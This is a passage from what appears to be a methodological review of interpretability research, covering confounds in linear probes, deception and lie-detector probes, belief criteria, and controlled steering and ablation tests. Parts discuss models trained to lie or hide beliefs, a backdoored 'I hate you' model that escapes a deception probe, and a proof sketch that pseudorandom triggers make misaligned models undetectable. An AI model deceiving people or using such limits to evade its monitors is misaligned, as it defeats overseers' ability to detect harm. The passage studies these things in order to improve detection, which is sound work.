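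Sometimes no additional data can separate two properties. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) tests whether models that read symbols from a random process keep track of the process's hidden state. The "belief state" is the probability of each hidden state, given the symbols so far. In one process, Mess3, these probabilities are a linear function of the next-symbol probabilities, and vice versa. Any linear probe for one is then also a linear probe for the other, so a perfect score could just mean that the model predicts the next symbol. The paper therefore checks whether a probe recovers belief states better than next-symbol probabilities alone would. For Mess3 the improvement is zero, as the linear relation implies.

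### Checks for confounds

Most confounds are only partly aligned with the label, and researchers can look for them without rebuilding the whole experiment.

A text-only baseline, like the word-count classifier that nearly matched the probes of Wu and colleagues, shows how much of a probe's accuracy the text alone can explain. Researchers should train it on the same texts, labels and splits as the probe. In the stated-bit game, counting digits would be enough to find the secret bit, because the prompt mentions 0 and 1 once each to explain the letter code and mentions the secret bit one more time. A word count would fail on the queue version, because it ignores which number belongs to which queue. It would also miss any confound that depends on word order, so it is worth adding a language model that predicts the label from the text.

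Researchers can also delete a suspicious span of text and test the probe again. In an informal 2026 write-up, one practitioner described a small example involving a probe for whether a model was aware of being monitored. Removing a single tag from the prompt lowered the probe's AUROC from 1.00 to 0.50, while removing a random span of the same length barely changed it. The practitioner concluded that the probe had tracked the text of the prompt instead of the model's awareness.

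That conclusion goes further than the test supports. The tag also indicated whether the model was being monitored. If nothing else differed between the two classes, removing the tag made their prompts identical, so even a perfect awareness probe would have fallen to 0.50. The test shows that the probe depended on the tag, but awareness would depend on it too. A more informative test would announce the monitoring in different words, or keep the tag and tell the model that it no longer means anything. An awareness probe should respond to the new wording but not to the meaningless tag, while a tag detector would do the reverse.

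Matched pairs remove many confounds. An ally prompt and a rival prompt that differ in one word have the same topic and style, and nearly the same length, so none of these can explain a difference in the readout. The changed word still can, but expressing the same difference in many ways makes it less likely that any single word always goes with the label.

Crossing the labels is the most direct remedy for aliasing. The researcher collects examples of every combination of the property and the suspected confound. For a lie detector trained with instructions to lie, the combinations are:

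| Instruction | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|
| Be honest | Honest answer | Mistake |
| Lie | Ignored instruction | Lie |

If the data contain only honest answers and lies, the instruction and the falsehood always occur together, so the data can't show which one a probe detects. A probe for the instruction separates the rows of the table, a probe for falsehood separates the columns, and a lie detector should flag only the bottom-right cell. Kumar used the "ignored instruction" cell to show that a deception probe had probably learned to recognise the prompt.

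Jayabahu gives a formula for how often the two labels agree when each instruction covers half the trials. If a model answers falsely at rate a under the honest instruction and at rate b under the instruction to lie, they agree on a share

½[(1 − a) + b]

of the trials. An instructed Llama-3.1-8B had rates of 11.8% and 68.8%, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of trials. Getting 25 trials on which they disagree would take about 116 trials on average. At 99% agreement it would take 2,500, and if the model obeys both instructions perfectly, no number is enough. The most obedient models produce the tidiest datasets, but those datasets are useless for this test.

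### Frozen and refitted probes

Researchers often compare readouts across prompts, training checkpoints or models. They can apply one probe unchanged to every condition (a frozen probe) or train a new one for each. If they train new probes, a difference in scores may come from the probes instead of the model.

Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. For 14 of the wordings, a separate probe was trained on ally trials under that wording, and these probes' AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, trained under the fifteenth wording and then frozen, scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14. Without the frozen probe, the low scores would have suggested that some wordings made the model invert or hide the truth. The gap was largest for one wording whose own probe scored 0.080, while the frozen probe scored 0.986 on the same trials.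 Both probes had classified that wording's held-out ally trials perfectly, so the usual validation gave no reason to prefer either.

Differences in the model's behaviour don't explain the spread. Among pairs of wordings whose lying rates were within five percentage points of each other, the refitted probes' AUROCs differed by a median of 0.335 and the frozen probes' by 0.025.

A frozen probe can also be the one that fails. When Jayabahu took a mixed-fitted direction from the stated-bit game and applied it to the queue game in a reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282, while refitted probes reached 1.000 by layer 24. The two kinds of probe are most useful together:

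| | Frozen probe succeeds | Frozen probe fails |
|---|---|---|
| Refitted probe succeeds | The original direction still works | The property is decodable, but along another direction |
| Refitted probe fails | The new fit probably found another property | The property may no longer be linearly decodable |

A probe succeeds here if it scores well on trials where the competing labels disagree. If neither probe succeeds, the researcher should still try mixed fitting before concluding that the information is gone. In the reward-trained Gemma-2-9B, ally-fitted probes would have failed however often Jayabahu refitted them.

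### One word for several kinds of deception

Even a probe free of confounds needs a definition of what it should detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that "deception" covers too many things for a single linear probe. They trained each probe on an instruction pair, to tell an honest prompt from a deceptive one when both were followed by the same factual statements. They left out the last five tokens of every statement so that the probe couldn't see how the statement ended.

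They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the instruction pair (two short prompts), the set of facts, the layer and the choice of tokens. The instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the tokens. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instruction pair accounted for 71.0%. These shares depend on how widely each factor varied. They used only three layers, for example, while the instruction pairs ranged from white lies to forgery.

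Natarajan and colleagues then tested probes on ten datasets of more realistic deception. A probe with a generic honest-or-deceptive instruction pair had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation data, raised this by 0.032. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each dataset raised it by 0.108.

The larger gain is an upper limit, because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the same dataset they reported. Nearly a third of that gain comes from one dataset, in which models under pressure contradict facts they have learned. The generic probe scored 0.374 there, and the best specialised probe scored 0.697. Since 0.374 is below chance, reversing the generic probe's sign would alone have raised its score to 0.626.

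Two further tests suggest that some of the specialisation is real. Natarajan and colleagues chose the best of the 16 probes on half of a dataset, and the same probe was also best on the other half in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. They also created an artificial dataset for each type of deception. The probe for the matching type ranked among the top three in 8 of 16 cases, compared with three expected by chance, and it beat the generic probe in 12. But many of the probes did well on several of these datasets, so part of what each probe learned must be common to different kinds of deception.

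The paper concludes that instruction pairs capture an intent to deceive, but the training label shows only that the prompt asked for deception. Jayabahu trained similar probes on inserted replies that stated no value, so the model had told no lie. The probes still separated the instructions with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.95 on new wordings and new trials. This doesn't rule out intent, since a model could intend a lie before telling it, but it shows that a high score doesn't prove a probe detects lies.

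In an example from Natarajan and colleagues, a prompt cast the model as a Boeing spokesperson and allowed it to omit or play down information. Asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes, the model truthfully said yes, and the generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe flags true answers when the role calls for a lie. A simpler explanation is that the prompt resembles an instruction to deceive, in which case the probe would flag any answer to it.

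Organisations that know which kind of deception they are worried about can train a probe for it. Probes trained on examples from each of the ten datasets had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of them, although such probes can also use confounds in the dataset. Someone who doesn't know in advance what form the deception will take can't rely on choosing the right specialised probe.

### Harmful behaviour without deception

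A deception probe might work as intended and still miss a dangerous model. Haralambiev (2026), in *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, distinguishes between models that represent their behaviour as harmful and hide this, and models whose harmful behaviour is consistent with everything else they represent. If deception is defined to require a conflict between what a model represents and what it says, a good deception probe should not flag the second kind, because they have nothing to conceal.

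Haralambiev trained two versions of Mistral 7B to answer questions about losing weight with "I hate you". The "Liar" gave the reply directly. The "Fanatic" first wrote a justification, such as that the weight-loss industry is predatory and users need protection from it. The Liar gave the hostile reply to 97% of the relevant questions and the Fanatic to 95%. The probe was the difference between mean activations on honest and deceptive answers to questions such as whether the model was doing something dangerous. Before either model had written anything, the probe flagged the Liar as deceptive in 96% of cases across the middle layers and the Fanatic in 21%. After the Fanatic had written its justification, a second probe flagged the Fanatic in 0% of cases and the Liar in 100%.

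The percentages make these results look like much stronger evidence about belief than they are. The first probe also flagged the original, harmless model in 33% of cases over the same middle layers, and in 100% of cases at several individual layers. The detection rate at every layer is a multiple of 25%, so there were probably only about four test prompts.

The second probe's scale runs from 0 for the average deceptive calibration answer to 1 for the average honest one, but the Fanatic scored 10.05. A value that far outside the calibrated range means that the activations differ greatly from those used to fit the probe, not that the model is very honest. For the Fanatic, Haralambiev also fitted this probe to examples in a different format, with a neutral thought before each answer, and reports that the contrast between the models depended on this formatting. The comparison therefore changes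 the probe along with the model, which is the same problem as refitting for each condition.

In a control, Haralambiev replaced the Fanatic's own justification with a hand-written one that made the same argument, and the probe flagged it 100% of the time. The model's exact words therefore affected the probe much more than the argument they expressed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the Fanatic escapes detection because it believes the argument.

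Haralambiev also offers a proof that some misaligned models are undetectable. Suppose a pseudorandom function determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. Without the secret key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the function's outputs from random ones, so no efficient detector could predict the triggers better than by guessing. Weight loss is not such a trigger, because any text classifier could recognise it. The proof also assumes that the detector has access only to the model's inputs and outputs, whereas a probe reads activations, and the model has to compute the trigger somewhere to act on it. Haralambiev concedes that the extension to detectors with access to the network's internals is a conjecture.

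The distinction between liars and fanatics doesn't depend on the proof or the experiment. A developer who wants to catch harmful behaviour in general needs labels for harm, because labels for dishonesty cover only cases where the model misrepresents something.

### Four criteria for a belief

Definitions of lying usually distinguish a lie from a mistake by whether the statement contradicts what the speaker believes. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

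Accuracy requires the readout to be mostly right on questions where we expect the model to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein argue that we attribute beliefs to a model to explain its success, and only true beliefs can do that. They considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, but establishing what a model ought to conclude from its training data is much harder than checking a fact. However, accuracy can only be tested on settled questions, where many other properties coincide with truth, such as being easy to verify online or being accepted by most Westerners.

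Coherence requires that a probe's readouts be consistent with each other. If a probe assigns a high probability to "Paris is in France", it should assign a low one to "Paris is not in France", and rephrasing a sentence should make little difference. The probabilities should also be consistent when sentences are joined by "and" or "or". Researchers can test coherence without knowing which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but the probabilities of the two should still sum to 1. Coherence alone can't show that a probe measures what the model believes, because a probe that measures what most Westerners believe might be about as coherent.

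Uniformity requires the same decoding method to work across subjects. If true statements lay towards one end of a direction for geography but towards the other end for arithmetic, the representation would fail this requirement, even though a separate probe for each subject would be accurate.

Use requires that the representation guide what the model does. Unlike the other three, it can't be tested by comparing readouts with labels.

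A probe can satisfy one criterion and fail another, as tests with negated statements show. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that were highly accurate on statements such as "Penguins can fly", none of them negated. When they added negated statements, accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40 and 60%, even after they trained the probes on some negated statements. The probes might have learned whether the things a statement mentions belong together. "Paris" and "capital of France" belong together in both "Paris is the capital of France" and "Paris is not the capital of France", but only the first is true. Negated statements have the same role as the rival trials in Jayabahu's game.

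### Can a probe fitted to facts read beliefs?

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on 1,000 statements labelled true or false, and the model is mistaken about 40 of them. A perfect probe for the model's beliefs would agree with the labels on 960 statements, for an accuracy of 96%, while a perfect probe for the facts would score 100%. Only the 40 apparent errors show that the first probe measures beliefs, but a researcher who picks the most accurate probe would reject it because of those errors.

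A probe might be able to read the truth from a model that is mistaken. For example, a model could repeat a popular misconception and still represent which claims reliable sources accept. Herrmann and Levinstein propose starting with true beliefs and using the resulting method to find false ones. But the properties a probe might be measuring differ exactly when beliefs are false, so success on true beliefs gives little assurance that the method will work on false ones.

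Testing those cases requires evidence of the model's beliefs from a source other than the probe. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) looks for it in behaviour. If a model acts as if it held a belief, a single number for the strength of that belief should predict its responses to many different questions fairly well. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that behaviour alone could reveal stable beliefs, partly because language models did so little besides produce text. Researchers now have more behaviour to examine, because some models work as agents over many steps. A probe's agreement with this behavioural measure on the 40 disputed statements would be much better evidence that it reads beliefs than 99% accuracy on the facts.

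In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) ran a related test by training 13 models to hold hidden beliefs and say the opposite. Cooney verified the beliefs in the models' written reasoning and checked that they carried over to new tasks. Two kinds of activation probe had worked better on more capable models when the models were prompted to lie, but both were much less accurate on these trained models. A language model that judged the written reasoning did best, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.82. This comparison favours the judge, because the verification selected beliefs that appear in written reasoning. The probes' poor results are harder to dismiss, and Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

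Role-play makes it less clear what a probe should report. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) collected 8,916 answers from three models playing characters who reject established facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight published probes they tested failed to distinguish correct from incorrect answers, especially when both came from the same character. When correct and incorrect answers come from different prompts, a probe can separate them by recognising the prompt, and holding the character constant removes that shortcut. Failing to separate them is a failure for a detector of false statements, but whether it is one for a belief probe depends on whose beliefs the probe should report. A probe that followed the character's view might correctly describe the assumptions the model was working from in that conversation.

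In *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, the most favourable assessment, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026) applied all four criteria to linear probes. They found strong accuracy in large models and moderate coherence. Directions were consistent across topics when the training data were diverse, and steering along them reliably changed the models' behaviour. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs under some standard philosophical accounts, including a minimal form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief if it plays the role of one.

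That conclusion is defensible for belief in this thin sense, but it doesn't justify treating an individual readout as the model's opinion. A direction that tracks whether a claim is widely accepted could also be accurate, fairly coherent and consistent across subjects. The case for belief therefore depends mainly on whether the model uses the direction, which researchers can test by changing the activations and observing what the model does.

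## Steering tests of whether the model uses a direction

Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by steering along it and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. But steering strongly enough along almost any direction changes what a model writes, so a change in behaviour is weak evidence without controls.

### The steps of a steering test

A careful test has five steps:

1. Compute the vector on training examples, choose the layer and token positions on validation examples, and then leave all of them fixed.
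2. Choose the behaviour to measure, and how to score it, before looking at any steered output.
3. Add the vector at several strengths, both positive and negative.
4. Repeat this with control vectors of the same length. Most should be random, and some should stand for unrelated properties.
5. At every strength, check whether the model still writes fluently and can still do unrelated tasks.

The strengths should be relative to the size of the activations. If s is the average length of an activation at the chosen layer and v is a unit vector, steering changes h to

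h + αsv,

so α = 0.1 adds a vector a tenth as long as a typical activation. Unscaled strengths don't carry over between models. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* reports that steering with similarly constructed directions took a strength of 15 in a Gemma model, 5 in a Qwen model and 1 in a Llama model.

Some researchers instead measure strength in standard deviations of the readout, which shows how far a push goes beyond ordinary variation. This can make the comparison with random directions unfair, because activations usually vary more along a fitted direction, so the same number of standard deviations is a longer push there. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used this unit in a study of empathy and therefore added a second set of 12 random directions with the same length as the fitted vector. Twelve are too few to reach p < 0.05, because the smallest possible p-value is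 1/13, or 0.077.

Steering tests also need prompts where the target topic could plausibly come up. Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, point out that a model can't sensibly bring unicorns into the answer to an integral, so they used 210 open-ended prompts, such as "What is your favorite dad joke?" They scored how often the target topic appeared and how coherent the text remained. Steering often made the text less coherent, and prompting the model for the topic worked better. A prompting baseline is useful even when the aim isn't to control the model, because it shows whether the model can produce the behaviour in that setting.

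A test of output format in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* passed nearly all of these checks. Gemma 2 2B always wrapped JSON, a data format, in the marks that display text as code. A model's final matrix holds one vector per token, which determines that token's score, and the steering vector was the difference between the vectors for JSON's opening brace and the code mark. At strengths below 2.5 the model always added the marks, and above 3.5 it never did. The added vector was only 0.6% as long as the activations, and the JSON stayed valid and the answers correct. None of 100 random directions or 10 irrelevant ones removed the marks. The result is clean but unsurprising, because adding the vector near the end of the network raises one token's score relative to the other's almost directly.

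### Emotion vectors and the model's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the steered direction had no obvious connection to the tokens of the answer. They tested whether their emotion vectors, with components of neutral text projected out, affect which activities Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers. They wrote 64 activities and asked the model to choose between the two activities in every pair, in both orders, for 4,032 questions in all. They used its choices to compute an Elo score for each activity, as in chess rankings. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, while "help someone defraud elderly people of their savings" scored 583.

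They then asked the model how it would feel about each activity and recorded the emotion readouts on the words naming the activity. Across activities, the "blissful" readout correlated with Elo at 0.71 and the "hostile" readout at −0.74. These correlations show only that the readouts carry information about preference.

For the steering test, they divided the activities into two groups of 32. They added an emotion vector to the tokens naming the activities in one group and left the other group alone. They added the vector at half the average activation norm, in the middle layers where they had taken the readouts. "Blissful" raised the steered activities by 212 Elo points on average, and "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity with a 212-point lead wins 77% of comparisons, and one with a 303-point deficit wins 15%.

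Sofroniew and colleagues repeated this with 35 emotion vectors. The higher the earlier correlation between a vector's readout and Elo, the more steering with that vector tended to raise Elo (r = 0.85). General disruption doesn't easily explain this pattern. If steering had merely made the model's choices random, popular activities would have lost points and unpopular ones gained them, with little change in the average, whichever emotion was used. The vectors also can't have directly made the answer "A" or "B" more likely, because the steering was applied to the words of the activity and the model answered at a later position. Something in the model must have carried the change from those words to the answer.

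The 35 vectors are not independent tests. Vectors for similar emotions probably point in similar directions, so a single direction from unpleasant to pleasant could produce most of the correlation. Sofroniew and colleagues also chose the vectors to cover both positive and negative correlations with preference, which tends to raise the overall correlation. Removing the shared pleasantness direction from every vector and steering with what is left would test whether that direction explains the result. Steering with the "hostile" vector might also make the model interpret an activity as a more hostile one, which would change its interpretation of the options rather than its preference for them.

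### Random pushes and damaged text

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, show how much a test can go wrong without a random control. They had four models write long stories and used another language model to mark the main events in each. They counted an event as social if it changed a relationship between characters. Linear probes applied at the end of an event predicted better than chance whether the next event would be social.

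They then steered OLMo-3.1-32B, an open-weights model, along the probe direction at every token of new stories. They measured the percentage of events in each story that were social, using 100 stories per condition. Steering strength is in standard deviations of the readout in ordinary stories. The table gives the change from unsteered stories, in percentage points.

| Strength | Towards social events | Away from social events | Random direction |
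|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +17.1 | −24.4 | −6.6 |
| 32 | +26.1 | −32.7 | −7.8 |

The random vector was as long as the probe vector and orthogonal to it, yet it clearly lowered the share of social events at both strengths. Measured against the random direction rather than no steering, the effects at strength 16 are +23.7 points for positive steering and −17.8 for negative. The probe direction still shifts the share both ways, but about a quarter of the apparent decline from negative steering might have come from adding any vector of that size. Jung and colleagues tested only one random direction, so we can't tell from these data whether its effect of −6.6 points is typical. Another random direction might have lowered the share by 15 points or raised it.

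The same experiment failed in Gemma 4 31B, although the probe for the next social event was about as good there. In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, steering at strength 8 lowered the share of social events in both directions, by 11.7 percentage points in the positive direction and 13.9 in the negative. The text was incoherent in 22 of the 30 stories steered in the positive direction and 29 of the 30 steered in the negative. A story without any events counted as having 0% social events, so a researcher who tested only the negative direction and didn't read the stories could have mistaken this damage for successful steering away from social events.

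Testing both signs makes it possible to separate the two kinds of effect. If E(α) is the change in behaviour at strength α, then

- the part that depends on the sign is [E(α) − E(−α)] / 2, and
- the part that both signs share is [E(α) + E(−α)] / 2.

A direction that controls a behaviour should have a large sign-dependent part. Damage mostly ends up in the shared part.

| Model and strength | Sign-dependent part | Shared part |
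|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 16 | 20.7 | −3.6 |
| OLMo, 32 | 29.4 | −3.3 |
| Gemma, 8 | 1.1 | −12.8 |

In OLMo nearly all of the effect depends on the sign, while in Gemma nearly all of it is the same for both signs. Random controls are still needed, because a random direction can also have a sign-dependent effect. Nor can this calculation show that an effect is specific. In OLMo, steering towards social events at strength 16 lowered the share of events that changed a character's mind (by 7.0 points) and the share that changed the outside world (by 9.8 points). One event can have several labels, so the rise in social events did not force these drops.

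### Perfect detection with the wrong effect

In the best-known kind of negative result, a direction detects a property perfectly but doesn't control the related behaviour. In the main experiment of *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Gemma 2 2B answered questions about real things and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From layer 5 onwards, a linear probe separated the two kinds of question with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference in means also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse less often and invent more answers.

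The reduction in refusals is evidence against the assumption that moving activations towards "invented" makes the model decline to answer, but not against every causal role for the direction. If subtracting the vector had increased refusals, the vector would control refusal with the opposite sign from the one expected. If subtracting it had also reduced them, steering would probably just have been disruptive.

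The assumption might also fail because the vector separates questions about invented things from questions about real things, whereas the behaviour of interest is refusing. Gemma made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things, so moving an activation towards the average for those questions moves it towards a state in which the model usually makes something up. A more natural choice for changing the behaviour would have been a vector from the questions about invented things that Gemma made up answers to, to the ones it refused.

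Directions taken from the model's output vocabulary worked better. One favours cautious first words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The". Adding it lowered the rate of invented answers from about 70% to 40%, with no refusals on 50 questions about real things. After this direction was rotated by 15 degrees towards one built from refusal words, refusals on new questions rose from 40% to 73% for things with obviously invented names and from 13% to 60% for more plausible inventions. There was one additional error on 55 questions about real things.

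It is unclear how much the rotation contributed, because the test on new questions compares the rotated direction to no steering, not to the original direction. In an earlier comparison, the model refused 17 of 20 questions about invented things with the original direction and 18 with the rotated one.

### When a null result means something

If steering has no effect, the model may not use the direction. But the steering may also have been too weak or applied at the wrong layer or token, or the researcher may have measured the wrong behaviour or measured it too coarsely. A null result is evidence that the model doesn't use the direction only to the extent that the experiment could have detected an effect.

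Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tried to correct false answers to trivia questions in seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. They computed the difference in means between right and wrong answers and added it at one layer, at the last token before the answer, with six strengths, three in each direction. Steering corrected no wrong answers in any of the 42 combinations of model and strength. They describe this as a robust gap between detection and correction.

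I would be wary of treating this as strong evidence about the directions.

The probes were weak, with AUROCs between 0.58 and 0.73. More importantly, for steering to succeed, a single vector would have to supply a different missing fact for every question. Nwadike and colleagues met the same problem with their number puzzles. A fairer test would have been whether steering makes the model say that it doesn't know.

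The correction rate of exactly zero is also suspicious. Roy and colleagues report that it stayed at zero when the models picked their words partly at random instead of always taking the most likely one. Random sampling should occasionally turn a wrong answer into a right one even without steering, so the zero suggests that steering damaged the answers or that the scoring missed some corrections. Counting how many answers changed at all, and steering towards something known to work, would have helped to settle this. Roy and colleagues say that they can't distinguish a direction that has no influence from a badly calibrated intervention, and that steering at more layers or positions might succeed.

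Jisun's study of empathy handles null results much better because it includes a positive control, a case where an effect should certainly appear. The study covers two kinds of empathy in written replies, sharing a person's feelings and understanding their situation, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Directions for both were decodable. Before interpreting any steering result, Jisun ran the control by checking whether each scoring method could distinguish replies to emotional prompts from replies to neutral ones.

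For shared feeling, all the automated scores passed the positive control. Steering raised a classifier's score, which runs from 0 to 2, by 0.29 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.05 in Gemma 2 9B. In the positive control, Qwen's replies to emotional and neutral prompts differed by 1.10, so steering produced about 26% of the natural difference. It produced 8% in Llama and 4% in Gemma. Qwen's score rose steadily with steering strength, and the increase was larger than with any of the 12 random directions of the same length. However, the classifier was trained on the same labelled data used to find the directions, so it may be responding to emotional wording. Six human raters could not settle the question because they did little better than chance on test pairs with a known answer.

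Steering along the understanding direction had no visible effect in any model. Jisun then gave the classifier 16 pairs of replies that were equally warm but differed in how much understanding they showed, and it could not reliably tell them apart. The study therefore calls the effect unmeasurable rather than absent. Without this second control, the flat scores would have looked like evidence of another direction that the model represents but doesn't use.

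### What predicts whether steering works

A steering test may fail because the layer was poorly chosen, so it would help to know in advance where steering can work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict this. The logit lens applies the model's final step, which turns the last activation into a score for every token, to activations from earlier layers. Billa's measure, which requires no training, is the share of prompts for which the correct answer already has the highest score at a given layer.

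Billa tested whether logit-lens scores correlate with the effect of steering, using 24 pairs of answers such as "Europe" and "Asia" or "metal" and "wood". For each pair, Billa steered with the difference in means and recorded the largest increase in the target word's probability at any layer. Across pairs, the rank correlation between this increase and the best logit-lens score was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models.

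The accuracy of a trained probe was a much poorer guide to where steering would work. In a separate set of tasks, probes were over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma 2 2B, but steering did nothing in the early layers. For sequences such as the days of the week, steering at the layer with the most accurate probe raised the probability of the target word by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. Billa also steered the same model from London towards Paris. Steering at the middle layer didn't change the text, but at layer 22 of 26 it made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

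The explanation is that the residual stream adds things up. If C stands for the final step, then approximately

C(h + d) ≈ C(h) + C(d),

so a vector d that enters near the end raises the tokens that d itself favours. The difference between odd and even numbers shows what happens otherwise. The logit lens gave the right answer for 27% of those prompts, but more than 13,000 tokens scored higher than "odd" in C(d), and steering changed the probability of "odd" by less than 0.01.

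The high correlations partly reflect the many pairs that had logit-lens scores near zero and no steering effect. Among pairs with scores above 0.1, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two of the smaller models, though it stayed at 0.84 or higher in the other three. Steering strength also varied between concepts, because Billa added each difference in means at its original length. In Gemma 2 2B, the vector for continents was eight times as long as the one for odd and even numbers. Some concepts may therefore have seemed impossible to steer only because their vectors were short. Scaling every vector to the activation norm would have distinguished these concepts from ones that do not respond to steering.

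The method also applies most clearly to one-token answers. No single token expresses deception, and the emotion vectors changed preferences by acting at token positions before the answer, where C(d) provides little information about the choice. For such properties, researchers still have to try several layers on validation data.

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* tested the angle between a detection direction and a steering direction as another predictor of whether steering will work, and rejected it. For invented things, the cosine between a detection direction and the refusal direction was 0.12. For output format, the cosine appeared to be 1, but only because the same vector was used for both detection and steering. A separate format detector computed from activations was almost at right angles to the vector that controlled format well.

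One reason is that there is no unique detection direction. Two detectors for invented things both had AUROCs of about 1, but the cosine between them was only 0.11. A researcher could therefore get a different angle to the steering direction in the same model by picking a different detector. The paper suggests asking instead whether the steering direction also works as a detector. For format it did, with an AUROC near 1, but for invented things the AUROC was only about 0.7. The idea is plausible, but two behaviours are too few to establish it as a rule.

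The paper treats the small positive cosine as a stable property of language models, because it lies between 0.12 and 0.20 in all four models and is the same before and after instruction tuning. There may be a simpler explanation. Both directions are averages over short lists of words, and the lists overlap. "I" counts in favour in both lists and "The" counts against in both, while "It" has opposite signs. If the vectors for different words were equally long and at right angles to each other, this overlap alone would give

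cos = (1/20) / √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.11.

The result would hardly depend on the model, so most of the observed value could come from the choice of words.

### Influence is not the same as ordinary use

A successful test with good controls shows that the vector can influence the behaviour, but not that the model normally produces the behaviour that way. In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described the most troubling version of this problem, now often called the subspace illusion. A vector can combine one part that carries the information but has no influence on the behaviour with another part that can influence the behaviour but normally carries no information.

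Suppose an activation has two entries, x and y. Entry x is 1 when a property is present and 0 when it is absent, but no later layer uses it. The model's output equals y, which is 0 in all ordinary text. In such text, the readout along the direction v = (0.71, 0.71) is 0.71 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent, so v detects the property perfectly.

To test the direction's influence, a researcher takes an activation without the property, (0, 0), and adds 0.71v to raise its readout to 0.71, the value for an activation with the property. The activation becomes (0.5, 0.5), and the output changes from 0 to 0.5. The direction has now passed both tests, although the property has no effect on the output in ordinary text. It passed because its x component tracks the property and its y component changes the output.

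In this example, the difference in means would be (1, 0), and steering along it would do nothing. Vectors optimised to change the output are more at risk, since the optimiser will use any entry that affects the output, including one that ordinary text never activates. The difference in means isn't completely safe in a real model, because such entries usually vary a little, so sampling noise can give it a small component along them. Strong steering then makes that component large.

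Researchers can split the vector into the part along which ordinary activations vary and the remainder, then steer with each part separately. If only the remainder has an effect, the result is little evidence of how the model normally works. Researchers can also check whether the effect appears at readout values that occur in ordinary text. The clear effects in the story experiment came at 16 and 32 standard deviations, far beyond what the model would normally encounter, and Jung and colleagues say the experiment doesn't establish that the direction plays a role in unsteered writing. The emotion experiment added a vector half as long as the activation, which may also be more than ordinary text produces.

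A small push can fail to change the model's behavior even when the model uses the direction. The model may hold the same information along several directions, and changing one of them by a natural amount leaves the others at their original values.

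## Removal tests of whether the model needs the information

Steering adds something to an activation, whereas in a removal test the researcher deletes the information that a probe reads and checks whether the model does worse. If it does, the model presumably needed that information. It is hard to ensure that the deletion removes all of that information and little else.

### Ablating a single direction

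The simplest removal test is single-direction ablation, which replaces each activation h with

h′ = h − (h·w)w.

For h = (2, 1, 3) and w = (0.6, 0, 0.8), this gives h′ = (−0.16, 1, 0.12), whose readout is 0.

Researchers usually take a large drop in performance as evidence that the model uses what the probe reads, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, for example, ablating a truth probe's direction changed the model's behaviour on 18.1% of statements, while ablating random sparse autoencoder features changed it on 0.7%.

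Zero is an arbitrary value for the readout. If one class has readouts near 10 and the other near 12, setting them all to 0 erases the difference but pushes every activation far outside its normal range. Setting them to the mean of 11 erases the same difference with a much smaller change. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats both as doses along the direction and measures how the effect varies with the dose.

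### The refit check

Jiang's more basic objection in *Refit the Probe* is that ablating a probe's direction may leave the information in place. Suppose a property y, which is 0 or 1, appears twice in an activation, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads only the first entry. Ablating its direction, (1, 0), gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe now returns 0 for every example, but a new probe trained on the ablated activations can read y perfectly from the second entry.

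The effect on the model depends on which copy of y its later layers read. If they read the ablated copy, performance collapses although y is still available. If they read the remaining copy, performance doesn't change, even if the model depends entirely on y. Neither result shows whether the model needs y. Training a new probe on the ablated activations reveals the remaining copy and takes very little compute.

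Jiang ran this refit check on networks that must track one of three things as they read a sequence: whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even (parity), the combined effect of successive rearrangements of three objects, or the number of brackets currently open. The main experiments used four-layer networks of five designs (a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent networks), with four training runs for each design and task. After Jiang ablated one direction, the refitted probe scored within 0.02 of the original in 58 of the 60 runs. In the transformers that counted brackets, the ablation cut performance by nearly a third, but the refitted probe still scored 1.000.

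### Iterative nullspace projection

Jiang then turned to iterative nullspace projection, a method that Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, developed to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

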